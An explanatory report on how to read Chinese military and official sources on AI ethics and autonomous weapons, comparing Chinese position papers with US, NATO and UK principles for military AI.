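# Chinese military ethics for artificial intelligence and whether autonomous weapons can be trusted

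## Who speaks for the Chinese military on AI, and how to read them

Military AI ethics concerns which wartime decisions a commander may hand to a machine, who is responsible for the result, and how far anyone should rely on what the machine does. Chinese writers on the subject include diplomats, Defence Ministry spokesmen, army engineers and university lecturers. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, found plenty of Chinese research but no publicly available official policy from the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Outsiders therefore have to piece together the PLA's views from texts of very unequal authority, and can easily mistake one author's opinion for the state's.

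### The Party's army

The Chinese Communist Party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission, a small committee chaired by Xi Jinping, the Party's General Secretary. The Commission decides strategy, doctrine and senior appointments, so a binding rule on how Chinese forces may use AI would have to come from it or have its consent. In 2026, a commentator in War on the Rocks wrote of the "hollowing out" of the Commission amid purges of commanders. The Ministry of National Defense is a government ministry that deals with foreign militaries and the press, and it does not command troops.

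### The basic terms

On 18 October 2017 Xi told the Party's 19th Congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Intelligentization covers every military use of AI, including logistics and training. Intelligentized warfare is a narrower term for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. For example, a brigade's software might merge radar and satellite reports, propose a plan of attack and steer the drones that carry it out. For *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) collected 52 articles on the two terms from Party, government and PLA outlets. Most of the writers never define intelligentized warfare, but they usually describe it as a new stage of war that combines human and machine intelligence. Intelligentization is still a priority, and *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*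 (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) links it to the PLA's ambition to match or exceed American military capabilities by mid-century.

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) gives loitering munitions as an example of systems that could qualify. A loitering munition circles over an area until its sensors detect something that matches its target description, such as a radar, and then dives on it. A decision-support system analyses information and proposes options or targets, but does not fire. For example, software might mark twelve vehicles in drone footage as probable rocket launchers, and an officer would decide which to strike.

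Writers on both sides of the Pacific describe a person's place in all this by reference to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and shooting:

- *In the loop*: a human must approve each attack. A drone operator confirms every missile launch.
- *On the loop*: a human supervises and can stop the machine. A ship's defensive gun fires at incoming missiles by itself while an officer watches with a hand near the switch.
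- *Out of the loop*: no human takes part after activation. A loitering munition has flown beyond radio contact.

These labels can mean something different in PLA writing. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), a newsletter from the American defence research organisation CNA, summarises an article in PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's official newspaper, on the future of command systems. In the article, "human in the loop" is an intermediate stage in which computers take over some of the commander's work. In the "human on the loop" stage, the commander steps back and intervenes only to change direction, targets or speed. A PLA author who writes that humans remain in the loop may therefore mean that commanders work with computers, not that a person must approve each shot.

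International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military gain. A commander may bomb an ammunition depot at the edge of a village, but not if the expected civilian deaths are out of proportion to the depot's military value.

### Ranking the sources

The papers that China files at the United Nations carry the most authority, because in them the state tells other states its position. In December 2021 China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented the country's first position paper on military AI, according to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021). He presented it at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the consensus forum in which states discuss autonomous weapons. China called on countries there to make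 new weapons comply with international humanitarian law and to reduce civilian casualties. China's *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, filed later under a 2024 General Assembly resolution, makes many of the same points and adds that humans must always bear final responsibility and must control the relevant weapon systems.

Such a paper shows what China is willing to say publicly, but it is much weaker evidence of what a missile brigade may do. The sentence on human control does not specify who must exercise it, when or how. Metcalf agrees with the analyst Helen Toner that documents of this kind are "more aspirational than actionable", and he concludes that they give little insight into how the PLA actually views the matter.

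Defence Ministry spokesman Senior Colonel Wu Qian told a press conference on 30 November 2023 that China wanted to keep the relevant weapons under human control forever, according to the transcript, *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023), from China's Ministry of National Defense. His colleague Jiang Bin said much the same on 11 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). These statements show that the position is current and that the military repeats it, but they are weak as independent confirmation. Wu referred reporters to the papers China had already filed at the UN, so his words and those papers count as one piece of evidence. Jiang was answering a reporter's question about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, as the published exchange, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, from China's Ministry of National Defense, shows. His reply was therefore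 partly a criticism of a rival, and a spokesman has good reason to phrase such a reply more absolutely than a weapons regulation would be.

The authority of PLA Daily is harder to judge. The Party vets its articles and the army distributes them to all its units, which Metcalf thinks gives them implicit authority. Yet Pollpeter and Kerrigan, who drew three quarters of their articles from PLA-affiliated publishers, warn that the ideas in them may not represent official policy. In a March 2021 column, for example, the editors asked whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in future wars and printed two answers. Liang expected machines to conduct nearly all combat, while Hong insisted that humans must hold the "right to fire". The editors drew no conclusion and invited readers to think about the question. Quoting only one answer would make PLA Daily appear to support it. A single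 article can show only that the institution allows the army to discuss a position. A position that recurs for years while its opposite disappears is better evidence of a settled line.

The PLA's own researchers rank below the newspaper. The Academy of Military Science is the PLA's main institute for doctrine and military theory, and the National University of Defense Technology trains its engineers and scientists. Their journal articles are the best evidence of what informed people inside the army worry about, and they give technical detail that spokesmen don't. But they don't show which worries the leadership shares. Metcalf describes a 2019 article in which Academy specialists list the risks of military AI, from leaks of soldiers' personal data through commercial software to a superintelligence enslaving humanity. Inclusion in such a list isn't evidence that the Central Military Commission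 is preparing for a risk. Reading many articles helps show which worries are common among specialists. Wang and colleagues went through more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that many of the Chinese experts it covers have misgivings about using insufficiently trustworthy AI in military settings, though the PLA may still buy systems that its specialists doubt.

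Civilian scholars have the least authority over the army but often the most freedom. Some are close to policy. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing has held an unofficial dialogue on military AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019, and the two teams have written parallel lists of definitions. The American list is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The Chinese list, Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), takes its definition of weapons and equipment from the PLA's own 2011 dictionary of military terms. That definition deserves more weight than the rest of the list because it comes from the dictionary.

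Other civilian texts have no visible connection with the army. He, Sun and colleagues (2024) discuss the ethics of military AI in *人工智能应用于军事的伦理问题*, published in a Chinese science journal. They work at Dalian Medical University, two of them in its student affairs office. Zhu and Su (2023) wrote *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a Tsinghua report on the governance of military AI, and one of them was an undergraduate in a college of building engineering. This doesn't make their arguments bad, but introducing them with "Chinese experts believe" would be misleading. The same caution applies to the Defense Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control Network's *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a draft that a non-government network proposed to the world, including China. Its fourth principle reads, in part, "Forbid the use of lethal autonomous weapons", which a hurried reader could mistake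 for Chinese policy.

### Reading what an author does not say outright

Metcalf adds a difficulty that ranking the sources does not remove. The PLA treats its plans for new technology as state secrets, and only the Party may recommend policy. A PLA researcher who thinks the army should worry about accountability for autonomous weapons will therefore summarise Western scholars who worry about it, so that he can get the concern into print without recommending anything himself.

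Metcalf's clearest example is a 2021 article on the ethical problems of lethal autonomous weapons by Zhang and Yang, two scientists at the National University of Defense Technology. The PLA paid for the research, and every work the article cites came from outside China. Metcalf's approach is to note which foreign concerns Zhang and Yang chose to pass on, look for places where they speak in their own voice, and compare the result with other Chinese texts. At one point they argue for themselves that the best weapon system at present combines humans and machines, which is better evidence of their view than the claims they repeat from foreign sources.

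The method has limits. Much of the scholarship on autonomous weapons is in English, so a Chinese literature review would cite many English sources even if its authors had nothing to hide. It is also easy to read too much into what a text leaves out. Metcalf observes that none of his sources on AI ethics discusses the Party, and suggests that its role may be implicit. He may be right, and his larger argument about autonomy and Party rule depends on more than this. But if mentioning the Party and omitting it both count as signs of Party control, no text could be evidence against it.

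PLA authors are not always so indirect. Hong stated plainly in an army newspaper that humans must hold the right to fire. In another PLA Daily article, which CNA summarised in 2022, a researcher at the PLA's Naval Research Academy argued that people must be able to monitor unmanned systems and intervene in their operation. The same researcher recommended incentives to keep skilled operators in the service and a common training programme for them. The taboo that Metcalf describes therefore seems to restrict discussion of large questions of weapons policy more than discussion of training and personnel. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, explain some of the vagueness differently. They argue that Chinese actors use ambiguity strategically, to balance international cooperation against national security. An engineer protecting himself and a government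 keeping its options open can write very similar prose, so a borrowed worry, taken alone, is evidence only that the subject is open for discussion.

### Has a policy appeared?

China did issue a high-level document on the ethics of technology a few months before Metcalf's article came out. On 20 March 2022, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, published a set of Opinions, available in English in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The Opinions set out five principles for research: advance human wellbeing, respect the right to life, persist in fairness and justice, control risks rationally, and stay open and transparent. They single out AI, the life sciences and medicine as fields where institutions must set up ethics committees and the state should develop norms and study legislation.

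The text never mentions the armed forces, the PLA, the Central Military Commission or weapons. PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, printed it in full the next morning, starting on the front page, under a notice instructing all regions and departments to implement it (*关于加强科技伦理治理的意见*, 2022). Front-page treatment shows that the Opinions mattered politically, but it does not make them military regulations.

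The Opinions probably govern civilian research and not the use of weapons, though they may also cover defence work done by civilians. Their principles apply to scientific research and technology development in general, with no exemption for defence, so a university laboratory or a company with a military contract would seem to fall under them. But the rest of the wording suggests that they were not meant for the army. One clause forbids any organisation or individual to carry out research that causes harm to human life. Taken literally, it would outlaw the development of ordinary artillery shells, which the drafters can hardly have intended. The system of supervision also consists of local authorities, civilian oversight departments and a national ethics commission, with no military body.

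The military has a slightly more visible role in the detailed rules that followed, the ethics review measures of September 2023. Ten bodies issued them, and the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Committee is the last signatory on the cover notice, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), from China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The notice is addressed to provincial authorities, State Council departments and "relevant units", a phrase that could include military ones. An appendix to the measures, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), lists research that needs a second review by outside experts. The seventh item is the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

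An autonomous weapon fits that description almost perfectly, but the articles never mention weapons or the armed forces. Article 52 defines the industrial overseers as State Council ministries, which have no command over a PLA laboratory. One sentence covers national security and state secrets, requiring people to handle them properly and according to law. The military signature shows that a body under the Commission agreed to the rules. It may have signed because the PLA has hospitals and universities that do research on people and animals. It is not publicly known whether any PLA weapons programme has ever gone before such a committee.

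The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments adopted the newest rules, which cover only AI, on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026). The draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required technology companies, universities and other organisations that create AI systems to set up or hire an ethics committee. A military policy would instead have to tell commanders what they may delegate to a machine and who must authorise an attack. As of October 2026, no PLA document that does so appears to be public.

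## What the PLA means by military ethics

The PLA has published no policy on the ethics of AI, but its writers have a well-developed general doctrine of military ethics. They treat ethics as a political matter guided by the Party, and they want it to produce soldiers who are loyal to the Party and effective in battle. Metcalf surveys these writings and finds them rooted in Marxist ethics and Xi Jinping's thought. The writers stress political goals and military benefits and rarely discuss ethics for its own sake.

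### The formation of soldiers

Most of the doctrine concerns character. In 2017 the Party directed the army to "Follow the Party! Fight to win! Forge exemplary conduct!", and the slogan now appears in military newspapers and on posters. Instructors try to cultivate soldiers with martial spirit, martial skill, courage and moral character. They hold up models such as Lei Feng, a young soldier whom the Party has celebrated since the 1960s for his selflessness. A conscript who spends his leave filling sandbags during a flood would fit this ideal. According to Metcalf, PLA authors often complain that young recruits care too much about individuality, money and their phones.

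The doctrine also covers some subjects a Western reader would expect. Tang, who wrote a 2016 book on the army's ethical culture, lists the development of high-tech weapons, the law of war and the ethics of warfare among the questions the PLA must settle. Another Chinese ethicist, Zhao Feng, argues that new technologies raise new ethical issues. This branch of military ethics first dealt with the duties of people in the defence industry, and PLA writers later extended it to soldiers who use increasingly lethal weapons.

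A doctrine about character is of limited help with AI. Training that makes a gunner braver or more loyal can't do the same for the software that picks the gunner's targets. Someone writing about that software has to ask which decisions it may make and what should happen when it makes a bad one.

### The Western tradition

Western military ethics draws mainly on just war theory, which requires a government to have a just cause for war and to have tried other remedies first. Its soldiers must spare civilians and use no more force than their aim justifies. These rules apply equally to both sides, and each soldier has a duty of conscience to refuse a clearly criminal order.

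Suppose a commander orders a drone pilot to destroy a convoy of lorries, and the pilot sees children climbing out of them. Under just war theory the pilot must refuse, and he shares the guilt if he fires. PLA doctrine would often give the same answer. China has joined treaties that forbid attacks on civilians, so a PLA pilot who refused could say that he was following the Party's own policy. The two traditions give different answers if the Party leadership itself wants the convoy destroyed. As Metcalf describes the PLA's view, ethical behaviour is the logical result of following the Party's guidance, so the pilot would have no separate ethical ground for refusing.

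In practice, American and Chinese military ethics overlap. Like the PLA, the US Army trains its soldiers in loyalty and selfless service, which are both on its official list of values. American law excuses people who object to all wars, but not a soldier who objects only to the war he has been sent to fight. The PLA also has a tradition of restraint. Its rules of discipline, which date from the civil war, forbid soldiers to mistreat prisoners or to take even a needle or thread from civilians. The remaining difference is who may judge an order. An American officer swears to defend the Constitution, so he can, at least in principle, judge an order by a standard that his commander doesn't control.

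The two traditions also agree that a person can't hand responsibility to a machine. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens with testimony by the American admiral Hyman Rickover that people who delegate responsibility still have it. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) cites a 2025 PLA Daily article arguing that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

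A just war theorist and a PLA political officer have different reasons to worry about a weapon that always obeys. Holland Michel (2024), in *'I'm afraid I can't do that'*, asks whether autonomous weapons should be allowed to disobey orders. A machine that always recognises a school will not protect the children inside if it attacks the school whenever it is ordered to. For the just war theorist, replacing a pilot with such a machine removes a person who might have refused. The political officer could see the same change as an advantage, because the software will not refuse. But he could no longer depend on the loyalty that years of political training were supposed to secure, and would have to rely on engineers to make the machine behave correctly.

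### What worries PLA writers about AI

In 2019 Cai and three colleagues at the Academy of Military Science published the list of risks that the previous section mentioned. Metcalf gives five that they treat as ethical:

- *Moral crisis.* An algorithm will make choices for an unmanned vehicle, and someone has to decide on its rules. For example, a driverless supply truck under fire might have to either stop or drive through a crowd.
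- *Military leaks.* Commercial AI systems may expose soldiers' personal data and so reveal military weaknesses. A fitness app could show an enemy which barracks had emptied overnight.
- *Gaps in military law.* It is unclear how to establish accountability when an intelligent weapon destroys a civilian target by mistake.
- *Subjective consciousness.* A superintelligence might improve itself until machines controlled society or enslaved humanity.
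- *Unmanned forces.* One side might fight with machines while the other still fought with people.

Only some of these five concerns would appear in a Western book on military ethics. A leak of personal data is normally a security problem, but it makes sense on an ethics list if the purpose of ethics is a strong army. Metcalf suggests that all five imply that intelligent systems might act independently or unexpectedly. That fits the truck and the superintelligence well but the leaks poorly, since an app can expose a barracks while working as designed.

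Other PLA authors are closer to the Western debate. Zhang and Yang, the scientists at the National University of Defense Technology, worry about whether algorithms can tell civilians from combatants, about collateral damage, and about the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful death. In a 2020 PLA Daily article on the "ethical black hole" of intelligentized warfare, Wu and Qiao add that soldiers who spend a long time on a virtual battlefield may become confused about real values and come to see war in a distorted way.

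### Humanoid robots and Asimov's laws

In July 2025 PLA Daily published a warning by Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang about humanoid robots. The newspaper didn't give their affiliations, according to Dang in *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters*. The three expected large-scale use of such robots to lead to "indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", followed by legal charges and moral condemnation. They called for ethical and legal research so that the military could avoid these "moral pitfalls".

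They also cited the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, under whose first law of robotics a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They wrote that militarised humanoids "clearly violate" this law. That is true, but a robot gun on tracks violates it just as clearly, as does any other autonomous weapon aimed at enemy soldiers. An army that accepted the law would have to give up all of these weapons, not only the humanoids.

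The authors would rather revise Asimov's laws. Red Hot Cyber's *China calls for ethical and legal review of military humanoid robots* (2025) reports that they want robots to obey, respect and protect humans, and that they want limits on the robots' use of force. But a robot ordered to storm a building can't both obey its commander and protect the people inside. Asimov dealt with such conflicts by ranking his laws, so that a robot must disobey an order to hurt someone. A weapon needs a different ranking and a rule about which humans it must protect. The law of war already has such a rule, which protects civilians and surrendered soldiers but not soldiers who are still fighting.

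Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023) make a better argument against the human shape itself in *Military robots should not look like a humans*. They argue that human likeness may create extra risks to human life, which would defeat the main reason for sending robots to war. For instance, soldiers who have learned to shoot at humanoid robots on sight might shoot a person at dusk. According to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, China's civilian guidelines require intelligent robots to carry markings that identify them as robots. Conspicuous markings would make a military robot an easy target, so an army has a strong reason not to copy that rule.

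The July 2025 warning isn't a settled PLA position. PLA Daily has also run a commentary on the combat advantages of humanoids, which OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into 'intelligent warfare'* summarises. In August 2026 the newspaper urged researchers to speed up their work on humanoids, according to a Reuters report relayed by TechSpot (2026). The two positions are compatible, because an army can study the ethics of a weapon while developing it. But the warning evidently didn't persuade the newspaper's editors that the work should slow down. Baptista, reporting for Reuters in September 2026, found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit.

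### Does remote war make fighting more likely?

Several PLA authors think intelligent weapons will make governments more willing to fight. Wu and Qiao write that these weapons may shorten wars but also lower the threshold for starting them, so that violent conflicts become frequent and the public grows numb to them. Hong, who argued in PLA Daily in 2021 that humans must hold the right to fire, makes a similar claim about remote attacks. His example is the civilians American drones killed in Southwest Asia.

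The argument has several steps, some of which its authors leave unstated:

1. Governments sometimes decide against a war because they expect to lose their own soldiers.
2. Remote and autonomous weapons reduce those expected losses.
3. The other costs of war, such as retaliation, don't rise enough to make up for this.
4. Governments will therefore start some wars that they would otherwise have avoided.
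5. The extra wars will do more harm than the new weapons prevent in each war.

The first two steps are plausible, but the last depends on how many more operations a government approves and how many fewer people each one kills. Suppose a government approves two operations a year with crewed aircraft, and each kills 200 people. If unmanned aircraft halve the deaths per operation, four operations a year would kill 400 people, as before, and a fifth would make the total higher than it was with crewed aircraft. Liang, who wrote the opposing half of the 2021 column, expected unmanned wars to have very few human casualties. If he is right, the last step would hold only if there were many more wars.

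I'd expect the third step to fail first in a conflict between equals, and Chinese scholars have supplied the reason.

Jia and Wang (2020), two civilian academics in Beijing, argue in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* that AI strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers and helps preserve the fragile balance between them. If both sides have swarms of cheap drones, the attacker loses fewer pilots, but the defender can do much more damage in return.

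Low casualties can also make it easier to stop a conflict. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, which he said was disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling off the strike would have been much harder if a crew had died. But Iran may have been more willing to fire because nobody was on board.

The deterrence objection is much weaker when a strong state attacks a weak one, as in the case Hong describes. People in a village under American drones had no comparable way to strike back. Wu and Qiao say that a side without intelligent weapons may turn to terrorism, which would harm the stronger state. But a government that foresaw the terrorism would have a reason not to attack, so this point weakens their claim about the threshold. The threshold argument is therefore most convincing for small operations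 against opponents who can't retaliate, and least convincing for a war between China and the United States.

Many PLA-affiliated scholars also fear that AI could let a crisis escalate into a great-power war that neither government wants. A Lawfare review of Chinese papers found that almost all of those that discussed escalation predicted that AI would make dangerous spirals harder to control. Experts at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale use of AI would make the outbreak of crises more uncertain. Deterrence offers less protection against this kind of war, because it works on leaders who are deciding whether to attack.

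Hong wants humans to keep the right to fire, but this doesn't solve the problem he raises, because human operators fired the weapons on the American drones in his example. Remotely piloted aircraft keep pilots out of danger just as well as autonomous ones do. Human control may prevent some wrongful attacks, but it doesn't restore the expected losses that used to make governments hesitate.

### Three principles in the Chinese debate

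Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson use official, military and academic sources to map the domestic Chinese debate, and they describe their study as the first to do so systematically. They conclude that Chinese actors debate ethics on their own political terms rather than reject it, and they identify three principles.

In the first, sovereignty replaces universal ethics, so each state works out its own ethical framework. Suppose two countries buy the same armed drone, and only one requires an officer to confirm each target. Someone who believes in universal ethics will ask which country is right, while someone who starts from sovereignty can accept both, provided that each keeps to the treaties it has signed. China's 2021 position paper at the UN accommodates both views by asking countries to uphold "the common values of humanity" and also to observe "national or regional ethical norms".

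Hong's article fits this principle poorly. He calls military ethics the moral cornerstone of the modern law of war, and he condemns American drone strikes for killing civilians. Both assume a standard that applies to Americans as well as Chinese. The principle may be a better description of how China wants states to make the rules than of how PLA authors argue about right and wrong.

The second principle is human control under the Party's leadership, and the third is the strategic ambiguity described in the previous section. The second principle is hard to reconcile with the articles Metcalf read, which barely mention the Party.

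### Why the Party is missing

PLA writing on ethics in general often refers to the Party, but none of the sources on AI ethics that Metcalf discusses mentions it. Hong bases his argument on the law of war. Metcalf had only a handful of sources, but Lim found a similar pattern in keyword searches of about 57,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. When the newspaper defended human command, it referred to commanders, the battlefield and the chain of command well over 20 times as often as to Party control.

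Metcalf's suggestion that the Party's role is implicit can't be the whole explanation. Readers of the general texts on military ethics also know that the Party commands the army, yet those texts mention it constantly.

Another possibility is that Chinese authors adjust their language to their audience. Ellis (2026), in *Silver Tongued*, coded 31 documents line by line, 15 from international settings and 16 from domestic ones. She concludes that China tailors what it says about autonomous weapons to appear committed to regulation abroad while keeping its freedom of action at home. That could explain why a diplomat in Geneva leaves out the Party, but not why Hong does so in a Chinese-language newspaper for soldiers, where an appeal to the Party would be welcome. Hong may have expected foreign analysts to read him, but the authors who do write about the Party could have expected the same.

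The foreign sources these writers read explain more. Zhang and Yang cited only foreign works, and foreign works on autonomous weapons discuss civilians, proportionality and accountability. Zhu and Long, also of the National University of Defense Technology, took up the ethics of war in *自主武器如何变革未来战争* (2019), a review of a book by the American analyst Paul Scharre. They present the book's central question as whether people should hand life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines. Writers who adopt this literature's questions tend to adopt its vocabulary too. But borrowing is less likely to explain the thousands of newspaper articles on command, because most of them aren't reviews of foreign research.

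A division of labour within the PLA would explain both. Political officers write about loyalty and the Party, while engineers and operational specialists write about weapons and command. Metcalf quotes one passage on military ethics by a political officer, which praises the army's heroic spirit and socialist values. AI specialists wrote the 2019 list of risks, and scientists wrote the 2021 article on autonomous weapons. If so, the two groups can share beliefs about the Party and still write very different articles.

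Lim qualifies all these explanations by noting that professional responsibility and Party control aren't separate in the PLA. An officer who defends the commander's authority may also be defending the officer corps against political interference. Lim's count therefore measures the language authors use, but can't show what they are trying to achieve with it. The division of labour is still the best explanation of that language. A set of articles on AI ethics by political officers that also left out the Party would be evidence against it.

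## Chinese and Western principles for military AI compared

China, the United States, Britain and NATO have all published principles for military AI, and they overlap a good deal. All hold people responsible for what the machine does, and all call for reliable systems. The Chinese texts deal more with how states should treat one another, and the Western ones with how engineers and officials should do their work. Since January 2026, though, the US government has been changing what its principles mean.

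### The texts

China's fullest statement on military AI is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which China's ambassador presented in December of that year. The State Council's November 2025 white paper on arms control, available in English from the ministry, has a short section on military AI.

The US Defense Department adopted five principles in February 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed them in a memo and told officials how to carry them out. NATO agreed on six similar principles in 2021, and Britain's Ministry of Defence published five of its own in June 2022. In February 2023 the Biden administration launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.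 *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) lists Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the signatories.

| Text | People | Testing and transparency | Other commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, position paper (2021) | Weapons "under human control"; a human as "the final subject of responsibility" | "Keep improving the security, reliability and manageability" of AI | No "absolute military advantage"; respect for "national or regional ethical norms" |
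| China, white paper (2025) | "Human primacy"; humans take "the ultimate responsibility" | A "quality control system and risk response mechanism" | No "AI arms race"; education in military ethics |
| US Defense Department (2020) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "Transparent and auditable methodologies"; testing within "well-defined uses" | "Minimize unintended bias"; ability to "disengage or deactivate" |
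| NATO (2021) | "Clear human responsibility" | "Verification, assessment and validation" | Lawfulness, including "human rights law"; "minimise any unintended bias" |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Appropriate care by the personnel involved | Methods and data "transparent to and auditable by" defence personnel | Compliance with international law |
| UK Ministry of Defence (2022) | Human-centricity; responsibility | Understanding; reliability | Bias and harm mitigation |

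China's wording has shifted a little over time. In 2021 it asked states to make efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time", meaning that a person could always halt the weapon. That clause is missing from both the white paper and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the English version of China's submission to the General Assembly. The submission does add a line on respecting human dignity and human rights. Only the 2021 paper explicitly asks for the ability to halt a weapon at any time, but the omission probably isn't a retreat, because the later texts are shorter and both refer back to the 2021 paper with approval.

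The white paper also states that human beings rather than weapons should decide the outcome of a war, a principle with no Western equivalent. Mao Zedong made much the same claim in 1938, when his forces were far worse armed than the Japanese. The principle is hard to apply as a rule for AI because it doesn't specify what engineers should build.

### What China asks for and Western governments do not

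Several of China's requests concern the balance of power. The 2021 paper asks countries, "especially major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and never to use it to start a war or pursue hegemony. It also opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty and territorial security.

A large state could build a drone swarm that can destroy a small neighbour's air defences in an hour. If the engineers have tested it thoroughly, the records are in order and an officer can switch it off, the swarm could satisfy all five of the American principles. Under the Chinese paper, the state might still have done wrong by acquiring it. The Western lists have a gap here, because they deal with how a weapon works and include very little about how it affects other countries' security.

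However, the Chinese rule is hard to enforce because "absolute" advantage has no agreed measure and every major power can describe its own programme as catching up. The rule also protects only "other countries". Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so by Beijing's reading the sentence on sovereignty would not apply to a swarm aimed at Taiwan.

Some of China's requests are about trade and have little to do with whether a weapon is safe to use. China opposes "overstretching the notion of national security" and wants states to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology. Grantland and colleagues call American export controls on advanced chips a key limit on China's defence AI, so China would gain directly if other states accepted this principle. China's interest doesn't make the principle wrong, and developing countries have their own reasons to want access to the technology.

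Chinese and Western governments both appeal to their own values when they set out principles for AI. The phrase "national or regional ethical norms" in China's 2021 paper looks like the sharpest difference in principle because it seems to let each state set its own standard, but Western documents use similar language. The 2021 American memo gives reflecting "our Nation's values" as one reason for responsible AI, and NATO's principles are meant to steer its work "in accordance with our values, norms, and international law". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as Grantland and colleagues quote it, objects to international efforts that promote "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". China's paper also asks states to comply with international humanitarian law, which suggests that national norms add to the shared rules rather than replace them.

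### What Western governments ask for and China does not

The Western texts are more specific about evidence. Under the American principle of reliability, every AI system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test it within those uses throughout its service life. Traceability means that the people involved understand how the system works and can audit its data sources and design. None of China's three texts calls for audits or mentions bias.

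For example, a drone with recognition software trained on summer footage might mistake tractors for armoured vehicles when a brigade uses it in a snow-covered valley. An investigator applying the American principles could ask whether the software's defined uses included winter and who tested it in those conditions. Under the closest Chinese provision, states should avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may cause serious consequences. An investigator could apply that provision to this case only after deciding what counts as premature.

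The 2021 memo also made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center responsible for coordinating the work and gave the services and Pentagon offices 14 days to name representatives to a working council. The council had 90 days to produce a first plan and 150 days to produce a final one.

Comparing an internal American memo with papers that China wrote for diplomats could be unfair, because the PLA may have detailed testing rules that it keeps secret and would be unlikely to publish in a diplomatic paper. But this explains only part of the gap, because the Political Declaration is also a diplomatic text and asks for auditable methods and data. China has also moved some way in this direction. Its 2025 submission proposes a testing and assessment system based on the risk of each use of AI.

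### Which principles bind anyone

The Chinese texts are addressed to states and contain no orders to PLA units. The State Council writes in its white paper that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". Breaking that pledge could embarrass the government, but an officer who fielded an untested drone would not have disobeyed the white paper.

NATO's members made a political commitment. They called the principles a "baseline" and added that these don't override existing national obligations. NATO has since set up a Data and AI Review Board to help put the principles into practice. The Political Declaration isn't legally binding either, but a government that joins it accepts that others may ask what it has done.

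Britain has gone further in turning principles into internal rules. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive to its staff on dependable AI, which requires each of the main defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. An inspector can question that officer, but may not get good answers.

The American principles fall somewhere in between. The 2021 memo "directs" officials to act, and its principles cover every AI system in the department. But Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo's six tenets for carrying out the principles don't have the standing of a formal instruction. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's standing policy on autonomy in weapons, has more force than the memo.

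For a report dated 14 October 2026, the GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had permission to hire ten people, but only three of the posts were filled as of February. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage. Still, the survey shows that a Pentagon team can ignore the tenets and keep working. No comparable audit of a PLA programme is public, so people outside China can't tell whether Chinese teams do better or worse.

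### The change in Washington

On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo setting out a new policy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". In its paper, China asks major countries to renounce something very close to this.

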